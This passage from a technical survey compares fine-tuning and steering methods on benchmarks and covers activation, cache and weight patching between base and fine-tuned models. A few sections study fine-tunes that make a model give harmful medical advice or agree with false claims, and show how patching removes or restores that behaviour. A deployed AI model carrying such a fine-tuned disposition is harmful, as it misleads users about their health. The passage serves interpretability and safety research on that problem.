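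Yin and colleagues think the other four tasks depend on knowledge from pretraining, and that extra parameters help the model draw on it. This explanation doesn't fit the Llama 2 7B results very well, since most of LoFiT's deficit there comes from SVAMP, which requires arithmetic rather than facts.

In Llama 2 7B, LoFiT trains 12,288 parameters and LoRA trains 4.19 million, about 340 times as many. Yin and colleagues understate this saving when they summarise it as 20 to 200 times. Even with the scaling factors from its first stage included, LoFiT trains only 3 per cent as many parameters as LoRA.

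On CLUTRR and MQuAKE, LoFiT beat LoRA and RED with 100 examples or fewer, and the three scored about the same with 300 to 1,000. Tests this small suit methods that train few parameters, because they have less room to overfit a few hundred examples. The comparison has no full fine-tuning baseline, and we can infer little from it about how LoFiT would perform with tens of thousands of examples.

### Block-output steering against full fine-tuning

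Adila and colleagues provide the broadest comparison with full fine-tuning. They trained four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on six benchmarks and ran the rival methods themselves, trying five learning rates for each. Their method applies a rank-8 linear edit to the output of every layer. They report that its average score is 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points below that of full fine-tuning, while it trains about 0.04 per cent of the parameters.

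The table shows the edited model's accuracy minus the fully fine-tuned model's, in percentage points. Winogrande is a fill-in-the-blank test with two options, and in ListOps the model has to compute the value of a long nested expression.

| Model | BoolQ | Winogrande | ARC-Challenge | GSM8K | AQuA | ListOps | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.0 | +1.9 | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.3 | −0.8 | −0.2 |
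| Gemma 3 1B | −1.3 | −0.6 | +0.7 | −1.8 | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | −0.7 | −2.4 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 | −3.1 | −0.9 |

In Llama 3.1 8B, the edit beat full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 points on BoolQ, Winogrande and ListOps, but scored 0.6 points lower on GSM8K.

These results are impressive for such a small edit, but full fine-tuning is an unreliable reference here. Adila and colleagues ran it once per task, while they averaged five runs for the other methods. In Gemma 3 1B, full fine-tuning scored 51.4 per cent on Winogrande, where guessing would score 50, so matching it means little. AQuA has 254 test questions, so a difference of 0.3 points is less than one question. The tables also omit the models' scores before fine-tuning, so readers can't use them to calculate what fraction of full fine-tuning's gain an edit recovers.

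LoRA outperformed steering on average in Qwen, contrary to the paper's claim that steering consistently outperforms LoRA. LoRA averaged 0.8 points above full fine-tuning there and steering averaged 0.9 below, though LoRA trained about ten times as many parameters as steering. In Gemma, LoRA averaged 1.7 points below full fine-tuning, entirely because of ListOps, where it trailed by 12.2 points with a standard deviation of 9.3 between runs. On the other five tasks, it averaged slightly above full fine-tuning.

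ReFT did much worse than either, averaging 2.8 to 10.9 points below full fine-tuning. The choice of tokens may account for this, as the previous section explained. The difference disappeared on instruction-following. Adila and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 52,000 instructions and measured how often a judge preferred its answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, with a correction for length.

| Method | Win rate | Standard error |
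|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 11.49% | 0.51 |
| Block-output steering, non-linear, rank 16 | 11.34% | 0.48 |
| Block-output steering, linear, rank 16 | 11.00% | 0.53 |
| ReFT, rank 16, every layer | 10.96% | 0.43 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 10.52% | 0.48 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 9.59% | 0.40 |
| ReFT, rank 4, four layers | 9.50% | 0.49 |

ReFT and linear block-output steering score almost the same when they use the same rank and layers. The last row shows the configuration from *ReFT*, which beat full fine-tuning in its original test but scores two points below it here. The model, training data and scoring rule all differ between the two tests, so either result could depend on the setup.

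Adila and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on GSM8K with reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose from 10.2 per cent to 84.3 with the linear edit, 84.7 with the non-linear one and 81.5 with LoRA. The model had a limit of 1,025 tokens per answer, so part of this gain may come from learning to finish within the limit.

### LoFiT and JoLA on the same benchmarks

Adila and colleagues also ran LoFiT and JoLA, and compared them with a version of their own method that trains one constant vector per layer. They applied LoFiT to every head, which removes its step of selecting a few heads to modify. The comparison with LoFiT is still useful for comparing sites, because offsets on every head amount to one free vector per layer at the attention output. LoFiT and the constant-vector method therefore have the same form and number of parameters, but add their vectors at different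 places in the model.

Some of the differences printed in the paper do not match its scores. Subtracting the scores gives these average gaps to full fine-tuning, in percentage points:

| Model | LoFiT, every head | JoLA | One vector after each block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −6.3 | −5.9 | −2.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −4.5 | −5.5 | −4.7 |
| Qwen 3 4B | −2.3 | −3.5 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −8.9 | −8.7 | −1.4 |

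The block output is the better site in both Llama models, about equal in Gemma and slightly worse in Qwen. The large gap in Llama 3.1 8B comes mainly from Winogrande, where LoFiT and JoLA scored about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. On the other five tasks, both averaged 3.2 points below full fine-tuning, while the block-output vector averaged 1.7 points below. Both methods learned Winogrande in the smaller Qwen model, so their failure in Llama suggests that training went wrong. The evidence that the block output is the best site is therefore fairly weak.

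### Training weights and activations together

The same study tested whether a LoRA update and a block-output edit do better together. In the joint version, LoRA has rank 8, the edit has rank 64, and a constraint keeps the edit out of the directions LoRA writes to. A rank-16 LoRA is the fairest comparison because it trains slightly more parameters in total than the joint version (0.90 per cent against 0.79).

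| Model and task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 16 | Joint, no constraint | Joint, with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, GSM8K | 32.2% | 31.2% | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, BoolQ | 88.2% | 88.4% | 88.4% | 88.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Winogrande | 58.2% | 64.3% | 56.9% | 59.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B, GSM8K | 23.4% | 23.8% | 22.8% | 24.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B, BoolQ | 83.3% | 84.8% | 84.5% | 84.8% |
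| Gemma 3 1B, Winogrande | 51.4% | 51.8% | 51.3% | 50.9% |
| Qwen 3 4B, GSM8K | 37.0% | 38.3% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B, BoolQ | 91.4% | 91.0% | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| Qwen 3 4B, Winogrande | 83.0% | 83.0% | 82.7% | 83.5% |

The constraint seems to help, since it raises the score in seven of the nine cases. The advantage over LoRA is much less clear, because constrained joint training scores higher than rank-16 LoRA in five cases, by at most 0.6 points, but 5.0 points lower on Winogrande in Llama.

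Adila and colleagues report that joint training gains up to 3.8 points over either method alone. That figure matches the BoolQ result for Llama, where rank-8 LoRA scored 84.7 per cent and joint training scored 88.5. Doubling LoRA's rank gives almost the same improvement. The algebra shows that the two kinds of update can express more together, but the extra expressiveness hardly seems necessary for these benchmarks.

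### AxBench and rank-1 ReFT

Steering researchers often want a model to bring up a particular concept, a task with no right answer to score. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark *AXBENCH* for this purpose. It has 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. Each concept has 144 training examples, half of which express it.

In the steering test, the model answers ordinary instructions while the method pushes it towards a concept. A language model grades each answer from 0 to 2 for concept use, relevance and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero in any grade makes the overall score 0.

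The detection test measures how well a method identifies texts that express the concept. Its score, the AUROC, is the probability that the method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Some of the texts without the concept use a related word in another sense.

Rank-1 ReFT, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, learns one direction $w$ of unit length for both tests. The detection score of token $i$ is

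$$s_i = \text{ReLU}(h_i \cdot w)$$

During training, the method adds the same multiple of $w$ to every token, and the multiple is the average of the $k$ highest detection scores in the text:

$$h_i \;\to\; h_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} s_j\Big)\, w$$

The loss rewards answers that express the concept and penalises detection scores outside the top $k$. With $k = 2$ and scores of 6, 4, 1 and 0, the method adds $5w$ everywhere and penalises the remaining score of 1. The direction must therefore respond strongly to a few tokens and make the model produce the concept.

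At test time, rank-1 ReFT replaces $h_i$ with $h_i + \alpha w$. Despite its name, it then acts as a steering vector, adding the same vector at every token, whereas the size and sign of a LoReFT edit depend on the token. Wu and colleagues choose the strength $\alpha$ separately for each concept by trying 14 settings on half the test instructions, then score the best one on the other half.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Detection (mean) |
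|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | – |
| Rank-1 ReFT | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.695 |
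| Linear probe | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.940 |

Prompting, in which another language model writes an instruction to include the concept, ranks first on average for steering. Its lead comes entirely from the 9B model, since LoReFT does about equally well on the 2B model. Full fine-tuning was tested only on the 2B model and 20 concepts, with 72 training answers per concept, which are probably too few to show its strengths.

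The methods rank very differently in the detection column. The linear probe detects concepts about as well as any method but barely steers the model, so a direction that can be used to detect a concept doesn't necessarily steer the model toward it.

A supervised steering vector, trained without a detection loss, came last in the original steering test, scoring 0.072 at layer 10 of the 2B model. Bao and colleagues later showed that the training method caused the low score. The same kind of vector scored 0.736 when they trained its strength along with its direction. Their best version edits only a few prompt tokens and trains on pairs of answers with and without the concept. It scored 0.803 in the 2B model and 0.905 at layer 20 of the 9B, where prompting still leads with 1.075. On 100 concepts in Qwen 2.5 32B, it scored 1.102 against 1.060 for prompting, so prompting no longer wins at every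 model size. The tenfold improvement from changing the training method also shows that a poor score can result from how an edit was trained rather than from a limit on what it can do.

### LoRA on attention alone

A natural test of the value-output view is to restrict LoRA to certain weight matrices and see how much its task scores drop. *ReFT* cites a 2023 comparison of adapters by Zhiqiang Hu and colleagues as evidence that LoRA does less well when it updates only attention layers. If so, this is evidence against the strong form of the view, because an attention-only update can change the query and key matrices as well as the value and output matrices, and a value-output update of the same rank could not express more.

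Differences in the number of trained parameters complicate such comparisons. In a layer of width 4,096 with four square attention matrices and a gated MLP of width 16,384, LoRA at rank 8 trains 262,144 parameters if it covers the attention matrices and 491,520 if it covers the three MLP matrices. LoRA on only the value and output matrices would need rank 30 to train as many parameters as the MLP version. Without this adjustment, the MLP version might score higher only because it trains more parameters.

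A proper test of the value-output view would also need to train value-output, query-key and MLP updates separately, with equal budgets, and compare each with full fine-tuning. If query-key updates recovered as much of full fine-tuning's score as value-output updates did, a good score for attention as a whole would not support the view.

The LoFiT and JoLA results also give little support to the value-output assumption. Both methods edit only what attention writes, and both score below full fine-tuning on average in all four of Adila's models. But LoFiT's offset can't change the OV matrix and JoLA can only rescale it, so these results don't show how well an unrestricted value-output update would do.

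### The scores side by side

The next table shows one representative model from each study. Only rows with the same letter can be compared directly, because they share a model, training data and test. Setups A to D come from *ReFT*, E from the LoFiT study, F from Adila and colleagues, and G from AxBench. The last row comes from Bao and colleagues, who later ran the AxBench test.

| Setup | Method | Site | Trained parameters | Model | Task | Score | Baselines |
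|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | LoReFT | Layer output, some prompt tokens | 0.031% | LLaMA 7B | Commonsense | 80.2% | LoRA 74.7% |
| B | LoReFT | Layer output, some prompt tokens | 0.031% | LLaMA 7B | Arithmetic | 42.6% | LoRA 46.9% |
| C | LoReFT | Layer output, some prompt tokens | 0.0039% | Llama 2 7B | Instructions (win rate) | 85.6% | LoRA 81.5%, full 80.9% |
| D | LoReFT | Layer output, some tokens | 0.014% | RoBERTa-large | GLUE | 88.2% | LoRA 88.1%, full 88.6% |
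| E | LoFiT | 10% of heads | 0.0002% | Llama 2 7B | TruthfulQA, MQuAKE, CLUTRR | 74.1% | LoRA 72.6% |
| E | ReFT | Layer output | 0.03% | Llama 2 7B | TruthfulQA, MQuAKE, CLUTRR | 70.5% | LoRA 72.6% |
| F | Block-output steering | Every layer's output | 0.04% | Qwen 3 4B | Six benchmarks | 72.7% | LoRA 74.5%, full 73.6% |
| F | ReFT | Every layer, some prompt tokens | 0.04% | Qwen 3 4B | Six benchmarks | 68.9% | LoRA 74.5%, full 73.6% |
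| F | LoFiT | Every head | 0.003% | Qwen 3 4B | Six benchmarks | 71.3% | LoRA 74.5%, full 73.6% |
| F | JoLA | Learned choice of heads | 0.007% | Qwen 3 4B | Six benchmarks | 70.1% | LoRA 74.5%, full 73.6% |
| G | LoReFT | Hidden states | Rank 4 | Gemma 2 2B | AxBench steering | 0.701 | LoRA 0.637, full 0.637 |
| G | Rank-1 ReFT | Layer 10 output | One vector | Gemma 2 2B | AxBench steering | 0.633 | LoRA 0.637, full 0.637 |
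| G | Prompt-only steering vector | Layer 10 output, a few prompt tokens | One vector and its strength | Gemma 2 2B | AxBench steering | 0.803 | LoRA 0.637, full 0.637 |

Whether LoReFT outscores LoRA depends on who ran the test. In the two studies by its own developers, LoReFT usually scores higher, with arithmetic the main exception. In the studies that introduced LoFiT and block-output steering, its average on question-answering and reasoning benchmarks is below LoRA's for every model tested. Researchers probably tune their own method most carefully. The later studies also used smaller training sets or smaller models, which may suit LoReFT less.

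The table has no row for function vectors because Todd and colleagues compared them with in-context learning, not fine-tuning. Their tasks also have short answers, such as an antonym or a capital city, unlike GSM8K problems. The most similar method in AxBench is difference of means, which also needs no training. It scored well below LoRA at all four sites, but it is computed from the whole hidden state, so its low scores aren't evidence about attention heads.

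### Equal scores from different changes

Matching full fine-tuning on a benchmark does not show that an edit makes the same change inside the model. In their joint-training experiments, Adila and colleagues measured how closely the LoRA update's effect on the hidden state aligned with the edit's effect, using Winogrande prompts in Llama 3.2 1B. The two effects pointed in similar directions without the constraint and were nearly perpendicular with it. Accuracy was 56.9 per cent without the constraint and 59.3 per cent with it, with standard deviations between runs of 3.0 and 4.0, so the two models could barely be distinguished by their scores.

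Two training methods can give similar scores on the task used for training but different scores on other tasks. Yin and colleagues used LoFiT and RED to train Llama 2 7B Chat on TruthfulQA, then tested the resulting models on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. The LoFiT and RED models had almost the same TruthfulQA accuracy, 54.5 and 54.0 per cent. On MMLU, the LoFiT model scored 40.5 per cent, about the same as before training, while the RED model dropped to 35.4 per cent.

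Bao and colleagues found a more extreme contrast. In Gemma 2 9B, a vector added to every token scored 0.886 on AxBench, and one added to a few prompt tokens scored 0.905. While steered towards a concept, the model solved 4.2 per cent of a small set of GSM8K problems with the first vector and 66.8 per cent with the second, compared with 93.0 per cent without steering.

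## Patching between a base model and its fine-tuned version

Researchers can move part of a fine-tuned model's internal change into the base model and measure how much of the new behaviour the base model then shows. This is a more direct test than comparing benchmark scores. Usually, they give both models the same text and replace an activation in the base model with the fine-tuned model's activation at the same site. In ordinary activation patching, the replacement activation comes from the same model run on a different prompt.

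Patching the fine-tuned model's activations into the base model tests whether they are sufficient for the behaviour, and replacing them with the base model's activations in the fine-tuned model tests whether they are necessary.

The method assumes both models use the same directions for the same things. This is plausible because fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, but it is a safer assumption for a small LoRA update than for heavy full fine-tuning. Most experiments so far use LoRA.

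### Attention head outputs

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), Prakash and colleagues studied entity tracking, the ability to keep track of what a text has said about each thing in it, such as which of several boxes holds the apple. They identified the circuit for this task in a base model and found that it was still present and did the same job in three fine-tuned versions. The fine-tuned models' own circuits had some extra components, which worked in the same way. Patching head outputs between the models suggested that fine-tuning had improved the existing mechanism rather than built a new one.

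This result favours methods that make a small edit and rely on the base model for the rest. It is less informative about where training changed the model, since a head's output can improve just because earlier layers give it better inputs. The study also covers only one task, and Prakash and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for others.

In a small exploratory experiment from August 2026, one researcher used head outputs to remove a behaviour from a chat version of Qwen 2.5 7B with a LoRA adapter trained to give bad medical advice. The original chat model served as the clean version. The researcher tested 784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP neurons one at a time by pasting in the clean model's activations, then built up a set by adding the best remaining unit as long as scores on unrelated science questions held up. The final set contained 17 heads in layers 12 to 19 and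 no MLP slices.

A language model then graded answers to 36 new medical questions without knowing which version had written them.

| Condition | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model, unedited | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| + 17 heads from the clean model | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| + three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| + one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |

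The direction in the last row is the average difference between the two models' hidden states. The 17 heads close 0.89 of the gap in safe answers between the fine-tuned and clean models, the example answers close 0.74, and the single direction closes 0.26. In Llama 3.1 8B, after the researcher retuned one setting of the search, pasting 14 units raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30. The clean model gave 24.

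These numbers come from one random seed and few questions. The control with 17 random units covers only a multiple-choice score, which rose by 8.0 logits with the chosen heads and 1.5 with the random units. The chosen heads also raised the score on the science questions by 4.3 logits, so part of their effect may be unrelated to medicine.

The researcher also added the direction to the clean model. The multiple-choice margin between safe and unsafe answers fell from 25.1 logits to −0.2, but 9 of 15 written answers were still safe, compared with 14 before the edit and 12 after adding a random direction of the same size. A constant vector could therefore remove some of the behaviour but hardly create it. The researcher did not run the matching test for heads, which would have meant pasting the fine-tuned model's heads into the clean one.

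The adapter was reportedly a rank-1 update to the MLP down-projection. If so, training changed no attention weights, and the outputs of the 17 heads changed only because their inputs did. The heads would then be a good place to block the behaviour, even though training put it elsewhere. However, this account is hard to reconcile with the first step of the search, which ranked all units by how much the adapter had changed their weights. With an MLP-only adapter, that change would be zero for every head.

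### A few directions of the hidden state

ReFT assumes that a change in behaviour needs only a few directions. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) measured how many directions of a fine-tuned model's hidden state the base model needs for such a change. The experiment used Llama 3.1 8B and questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with offsets of up to 95 months. The base model answered 36.3 per cent of the 1,074 questions correctly. It made no mistakes when the count stayed within the calendar year, but many when it went past December.

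They trained two LoRA adapters, each in the MLP of a single early layer, on counts that end within two years. One learned from the correct answers in the usual way and reached 71.9 per cent. The other never received any feedback on its answers. Its loss depended only on the hidden state at layer 18, where earlier work had found that the model represents numbers on circles. The loss pulled each number $v$ towards its ideal place on a circle with period $T$:

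$$u_v = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi v}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi v}{T}\right)$$

With $T = 10$, for example, the numbers 3 and 13 belong at the same point, and with $T = 2$ all even numbers do. Training on the circles for periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 brought accuracy to 73.3 per cent.

To patch between models, Todd and colleagues recorded the difference between the fine-tuned and base hidden states at layer 18 for the last token of each question. They used singular value decomposition to find the $k$ directions along which these differences were largest. With those directions as the columns of $V$, the patch is

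$$h_{\text{base}} \;\to\; h_{\text{base}} + VV^\top (h_{\text{FT}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

The term in brackets is the oracle edit, so the patch keeps only the part of it that lies in $k$ directions. The table gives the accuracies as recovered fractions.

| Directions patched | Answer-trained LoRA | Recovered fraction | Circle-trained LoRA | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.1% | 0.50 | 49.2% | 0.35 |
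| 4 | 57.3% | 0.59 | 53.7% | 0.47 |
| 16 | 65.5% | 0.82 | 68.9% | 0.88 |
| 64 | 71.3% | 0.98 | 73.0% | 0.99 |

The paper reports that 16 directions recover about 91 to 94 per cent of the fine-tuned performance. This figure is the patched model's accuracy divided by the fine-tuned model's, and the unpatched base model would already score about 50 per cent on it. Measured from that baseline, the patch closes about 82 to 88 per cent of the gap between the two models. Because it uses only 16 of 4,096 dimensions, the result is still strong support for the idea that a low-rank change can be enough.

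Random subspaces of the same rank had almost no effect, and accuracy was at most 37.2 per cent. This control has the same weakness as the projection test by Sato and colleagues, because a random 16-dimensional subspace contains on average only about 0.4 per cent of the squared length of any difference vector.

Training changed the model in layers 3 and 4, where the adapters sit, so a patch at layer 18 carries over the effects of all the fine-tuned layers up to that point. When Todd and colleagues trained adapters in the MLPs of single layers after about layer 14, accuracy hardly improved. A patch can therefore succeed at a depth where training an MLP update would fail, so it doesn't reliably show where to train an edit.

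### What the 16 directions carry

The circle-trained adapter allows an unusual test because we know exactly which coordinates its training targeted, the 14 dimensions that define the circles. If those dimensions carried the improvement, patching them into the base model should improve its answers, but doing so raised accuracy only from 36.3 to 37.3 per cent.

The choice of circles mattered during training. An adapter trained towards ideal circles in random planes scored 28.4 per cent, worse than the base model. So a loss on the right coordinates improved the model, though most of the improvement came from changes outside those coordinates.

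Todd and colleagues examined the 16 directions of largest difference. For the circle-trained adapter, the number of months to add explained 64 per cent of the variation between questions along these directions, and the sum of the two numbers explained 44 per cent. Judging by variation alone, the directions mainly encode the number of months to add.

Patching showed instead that the base model benefits mainly from a cleaner representation of the sum. When the researchers replaced each question's coordinates in the 16 directions with the average over all questions with the same sum, accuracy was 60.5 per cent, which recovered about 0.65 of the gain. Averaging over questions with the same number to add gave 22.2 per cent, well below the base model's accuracy. The corresponding figures for the answer-trained adapter were 62.9 and 38.5 per cent. The circle training had targeted the starting month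 and the number to add, and apparently improved the representation of the sum as a side effect.

### A task that needs many more directions

The second task was to predict line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width. The base model's first predicted break missed the correct position by an average of 13.5 characters. The average miss fell to 4.6 characters with an adapter trained on the text, and to 7.3 with one trained only on an ideal internal representation of the character count. Both were rank-1 LoRA adapters applied to layers 0 to 5.

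Todd and colleagues patched from the second adapter at layer 5. Patching 16 directions made the base model worse, with an average error of 16.1 characters, and patching 64 made no real difference. With 1,024 directions, a quarter of the hidden state, the error fell to 9.3 characters, a recovered fraction of 0.68. Patching the whole hidden state necessarily recovered everything, since the adapter made no changes above layer 5.

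The number of directions needed also depended on depth. At layers 14 to 20, 64 directions were enough to reduce the error to about 9.3. For the adapter trained on text, 64 directions recovered almost the whole gain from layer 8 onwards. Early in the network, the directions in which two models differ most need not be the ones that matter for the task. Later layers probably compress the useful part of the change into fewer directions.

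A rank-1 adapter can therefore produce a change in the hidden state that takes hundreds of directions to transfer. The low rank of an update limits what each matrix can add to its own output, but the change can have more dimensions after several layers have processed it. These results support low-rank edits at a well-chosen layer for some tasks, but not a general rule that fine-tuning changes only a few directions. They also cover only LoRA. Todd and colleagues fully fine-tuned the model on the months task and got 63.2 per cent, but did not patch from that model.

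### Keys and values of earlier tokens

When a model generates text, it stores the key and value vectors of every earlier token in each attention layer, in a KV cache, so that it does not need to compute them again. In an ordinary transformer, earlier tokens affect later ones only through this cache. *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026) used it to separate two possible effects of fine-tuning, a change in how the model processes the prompt and a change in how it produces each new token.

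The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3.5 4B and Llama 3.1 8B on 12 tasks, with rank-32 LoRA adapters on all the linear matrices. The tasks covered conventions (such as always answering in German), dispositions (such as giving harmful advice) and capabilities (such as extracting a record from a text). In each pair of a base model and its fine-tuned version, one model then generated its answer using the other's cache. The researchers replaced the cache for all of the prompt except its last token, for the whole prompt, or for the prompt and each generated token.

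| Behaviour | Fine-tuned cache, base model | Base cache, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Answering in German, refusing, writing in lowercase | Mostly appears | Mostly disappears |
| Reasoning step by step when told not to | Appears | Disappears in Qwen, survives in Llama |
| Harmful advice, agreeing with false claims | Appears to a large degree | Mostly disappears |
| Extracting records, parsing sentences | Does not appear | Survives unless the cache of generated tokens is also replaced |
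| Writing Georgian and Hungarian words phonetically | Appears in part | Largely survives |

The broad pattern holds in all three models, with some exceptions. In Qwen 2.5, the habit of writing in lowercase transferred only about halfway in either direction. Bad advice was also rare even in the fine-tuned models. The medical fine-tune of Qwen 2.5 gave seriously harmful answers 7.2 per cent of the time, and the base model given the fine-tune's full cache did so 4.8 per cent of the time, a recovered fraction of 0.67. The Llama result for step-by-step reasoning is weaker evidence, because the base model already reasoned this way fairly often.

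Loos and Eberle suggest that for conventions and dispositions, LoRA works like steering written into the prompt. The base model can already answer in German or refuse when explicitly instructed to, and the altered cache has much the same effect as such an instruction. For capabilities, the base model lacks something that the fine-tuned weights supply as the model generates each token.

LoReFT, which also edits only the prompt, showed a similar division between following instructions and multi-step arithmetic. This similarity is suggestive at best, because nobody has run LoReFT and cache patching on the same tasks.

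A cache may still be able to hold capabilities, even though patching it failed to move them. Loos and Eberle cite work in which researchers trained keys and values directly and matched the accuracy of fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Their own result covers only what ordinary LoRA training puts in the cache.

### Keys and values together

Cache patching moves keys and values together, so it does not test the value-output view. If German answers transfer, either the keys or the values could be responsible. To separate them, one could patch only the values and keep the base model's keys, then do the reverse.

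Loos and Eberle cite one such comparison, in which Lin and colleagues reused a base model's cache in its instruction-tuned version. This made most of the models they tested more harmful, and they found that the values mattered more than the keys. The result fits the value-output view, although it concerns losing safety training rather than gaining a new behaviour.

A learned prefix shows why the distinction matters. A prefix is an extra set of trained keys and values placed before the text. Suppose a head gives one prefix token a share $a_p$ of its attention, and that the prefix value is $v_p$. The other tokens then divide the remaining attention in the same proportions as before, so within that layer the head's average value is

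$$a_p v_p + (1 - a_p)\sum_j a_j v_j$$

where $a_j$ are the attention weights without the prefix. The prefix shrinks the old output and adds a multiple of a fixed vector. It behaves rather like a trained offset whose strength depends on the query, and it cannot make the head prefer one word of the text to another. Loos and Eberle cite theoretical work by Petrov and colleagues that makes this point. A patched cache has no such limit, because it replaces the keys and values of the text itself.

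### Template tokens

Loos and Eberle also replaced the cache one token at a time, to find which positions mattered. After replacing the first $k$ positions, they compared the model's predictions for the next token with those of the base and fine-tuned models:

$$s(k) = \frac{D_{\text{base}}(k)}{D_{\text{FT}}(k) + D_{\text{base}}(k)}$$

Each $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the patched model's predictions and those of the named reference model. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A score of 0 means the patched model's predictions match the base model's, and 1 means they match the fine-tuned model's. If the patched model is three times as far from the base model as from the fine-tuned one, the score is 0.75. The score doesn't show whether the patch has pushed the model away from both.

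The score rose in sudden steps. In Qwen 2.5, much of the change towards German or lowercase came from a few tokens in the system prompt, which names the model, and from the fixed markers that separate the parts of a conversation. The user's question added little. The last token of the prompt had a particularly large effect on dispositions. In Qwen 3.5, which had no system prompt, nearly all the change for conventions and dispositions came from nine fixed tokens just before the answer.

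These tokens were the same in every training example. Loos and Eberle suggest that training may write a behaviour into positions where the tokens don't vary. If they are right, the location partly reflects the format of the training data, not just how the model represents German or bad advice. Training with varied system prompts would be a good test of this.

Related work that they summarise supports the same conclusion. Zhao and colleagues restored normal behaviour in misaligned fine-tuned models by patching in the base model's cache for everything before the user's question. Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in the difference between the two models' activations, even at the first few tokens of unrelated text. These traces are weaker evidence than a successful patch, since the behaviour might not depend on them.

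### Learning rate and full fine-tuning

The main cache experiments used one learning rate for LoRA, $10^{-5}$. At that rate, a model trained to answer in German went back to other languages when the base model's cache replaced its own for all but the last prompt token. Loos and Eberle repeated the test on Qwen 2.5 with higher rates. With the base cache, 64 per cent of answers were still in German at $10^{-4}$, and 86 per cent at $2 \times 10^{-4}$. Moving the fine-tuned cache into the base model still produced German answers 78 to 97 per cent of the time. Stronger training had given the model a second way to produce the behaviour that did not depend on how it had processed most of the prompt.

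Full fine-tuning followed almost the same curve as LoRA, but at lower learning rates. The model kept answering in German in 11 per cent of cases at a rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, in about 60 per cent at $10^{-5}$ and in 97 per cent at $3 \times 10^{-5}$. The two curves nearly coincide when the full fine-tuning rates are multiplied by 7.7, a factor that Loos and Eberle fitted to these runs.

At the highest rate, the cache also stopped being sufficient. The fully fine-tuned model answered in German almost every time, but the base model did so in only 21 per cent of answers when given its cache. How hard the researchers trained the model could therefore determine whether the same behaviour depended on the cache, on the weights used during generation, or on either. A claim that German "lives in the cache" is incomplete without the training recipe.

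The broad difference between conventions and capabilities remained when Loos and Eberle fully fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama on six of the tasks, at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. Their caches mostly transferred behaviour about as much as those of the LoRA models, and still failed to transfer record extraction. When using the base model's prompt cache, however, the fully fine-tuned models followed their conventions in 62 to 100 per cent of answers, compared with 0 to 47 per cent for the LoRA models. Since $10^{-5}$ is a high rate for full fine-tuning, this gap probably reflects the strength of training more than the choice of method.

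### Moving weights instead of activations

None of these experiments isolates the components that training changed, because a patched activation also carries the effects of earlier layers. Patching the weights avoids this. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the input fixed and copied the weights of one attention head or MLP neuron from a fine-tuned model into its base model. All other weights stayed the same, so the head or neuron received the same input from earlier layers as it would in the base model.

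The researchers mainly used three released pairs of base and instruction-tuned Llama models, with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. The two models in each pair differ throughout their weights and in many abilities, unlike a base model and the same model with a LoRA adapter for a single task. The researchers studied six instructions whose results a program can check, such as writing entirely in capital letters or using no commas.

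They did not score each component by whether the model obeyed. Instead they computed a direction $v$ for each instruction, the average difference between the tuned model's hidden states with and without that instruction. They then measured how far one component's weights moved the base model towards it:

$$E_w(c) = \text{mean}\left[\frac{F(\text{base with } c \text{ replaced}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})}\right]$$

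Here $F$ is the cosine similarity between the hidden state at a chosen layer and $v$. If the similarity is 0.2 in the base model, 0.6 in the tuned model and 0.24 after the replacement, the component scores 0.1. The score is the fraction of the change in an internal state, rather than in behaviour, that the replacement recovers.

The study uses only the six instructions for which adding $v$ to the base model worked well enough to give a reliable measure. The directions for the rest of the benchmark were too weak. The results may therefore not hold for behaviours that a steering vector can't capture.

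Testing every neuron took about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and about 20 days for the largest. Sun and colleagues therefore also used a gradient estimate, like the shortcut for ranking function vector heads. It multiplies each weight's change in training by the sensitivity of $F$ to that weight, then adds up the results for each component. The estimate takes less than 30 seconds even for the largest model. It found 80 per cent of the 1,000 neurons that exact patching ranked highest in the smallest model, but only about half in the other two.

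### Early neurons and middle-layer heads

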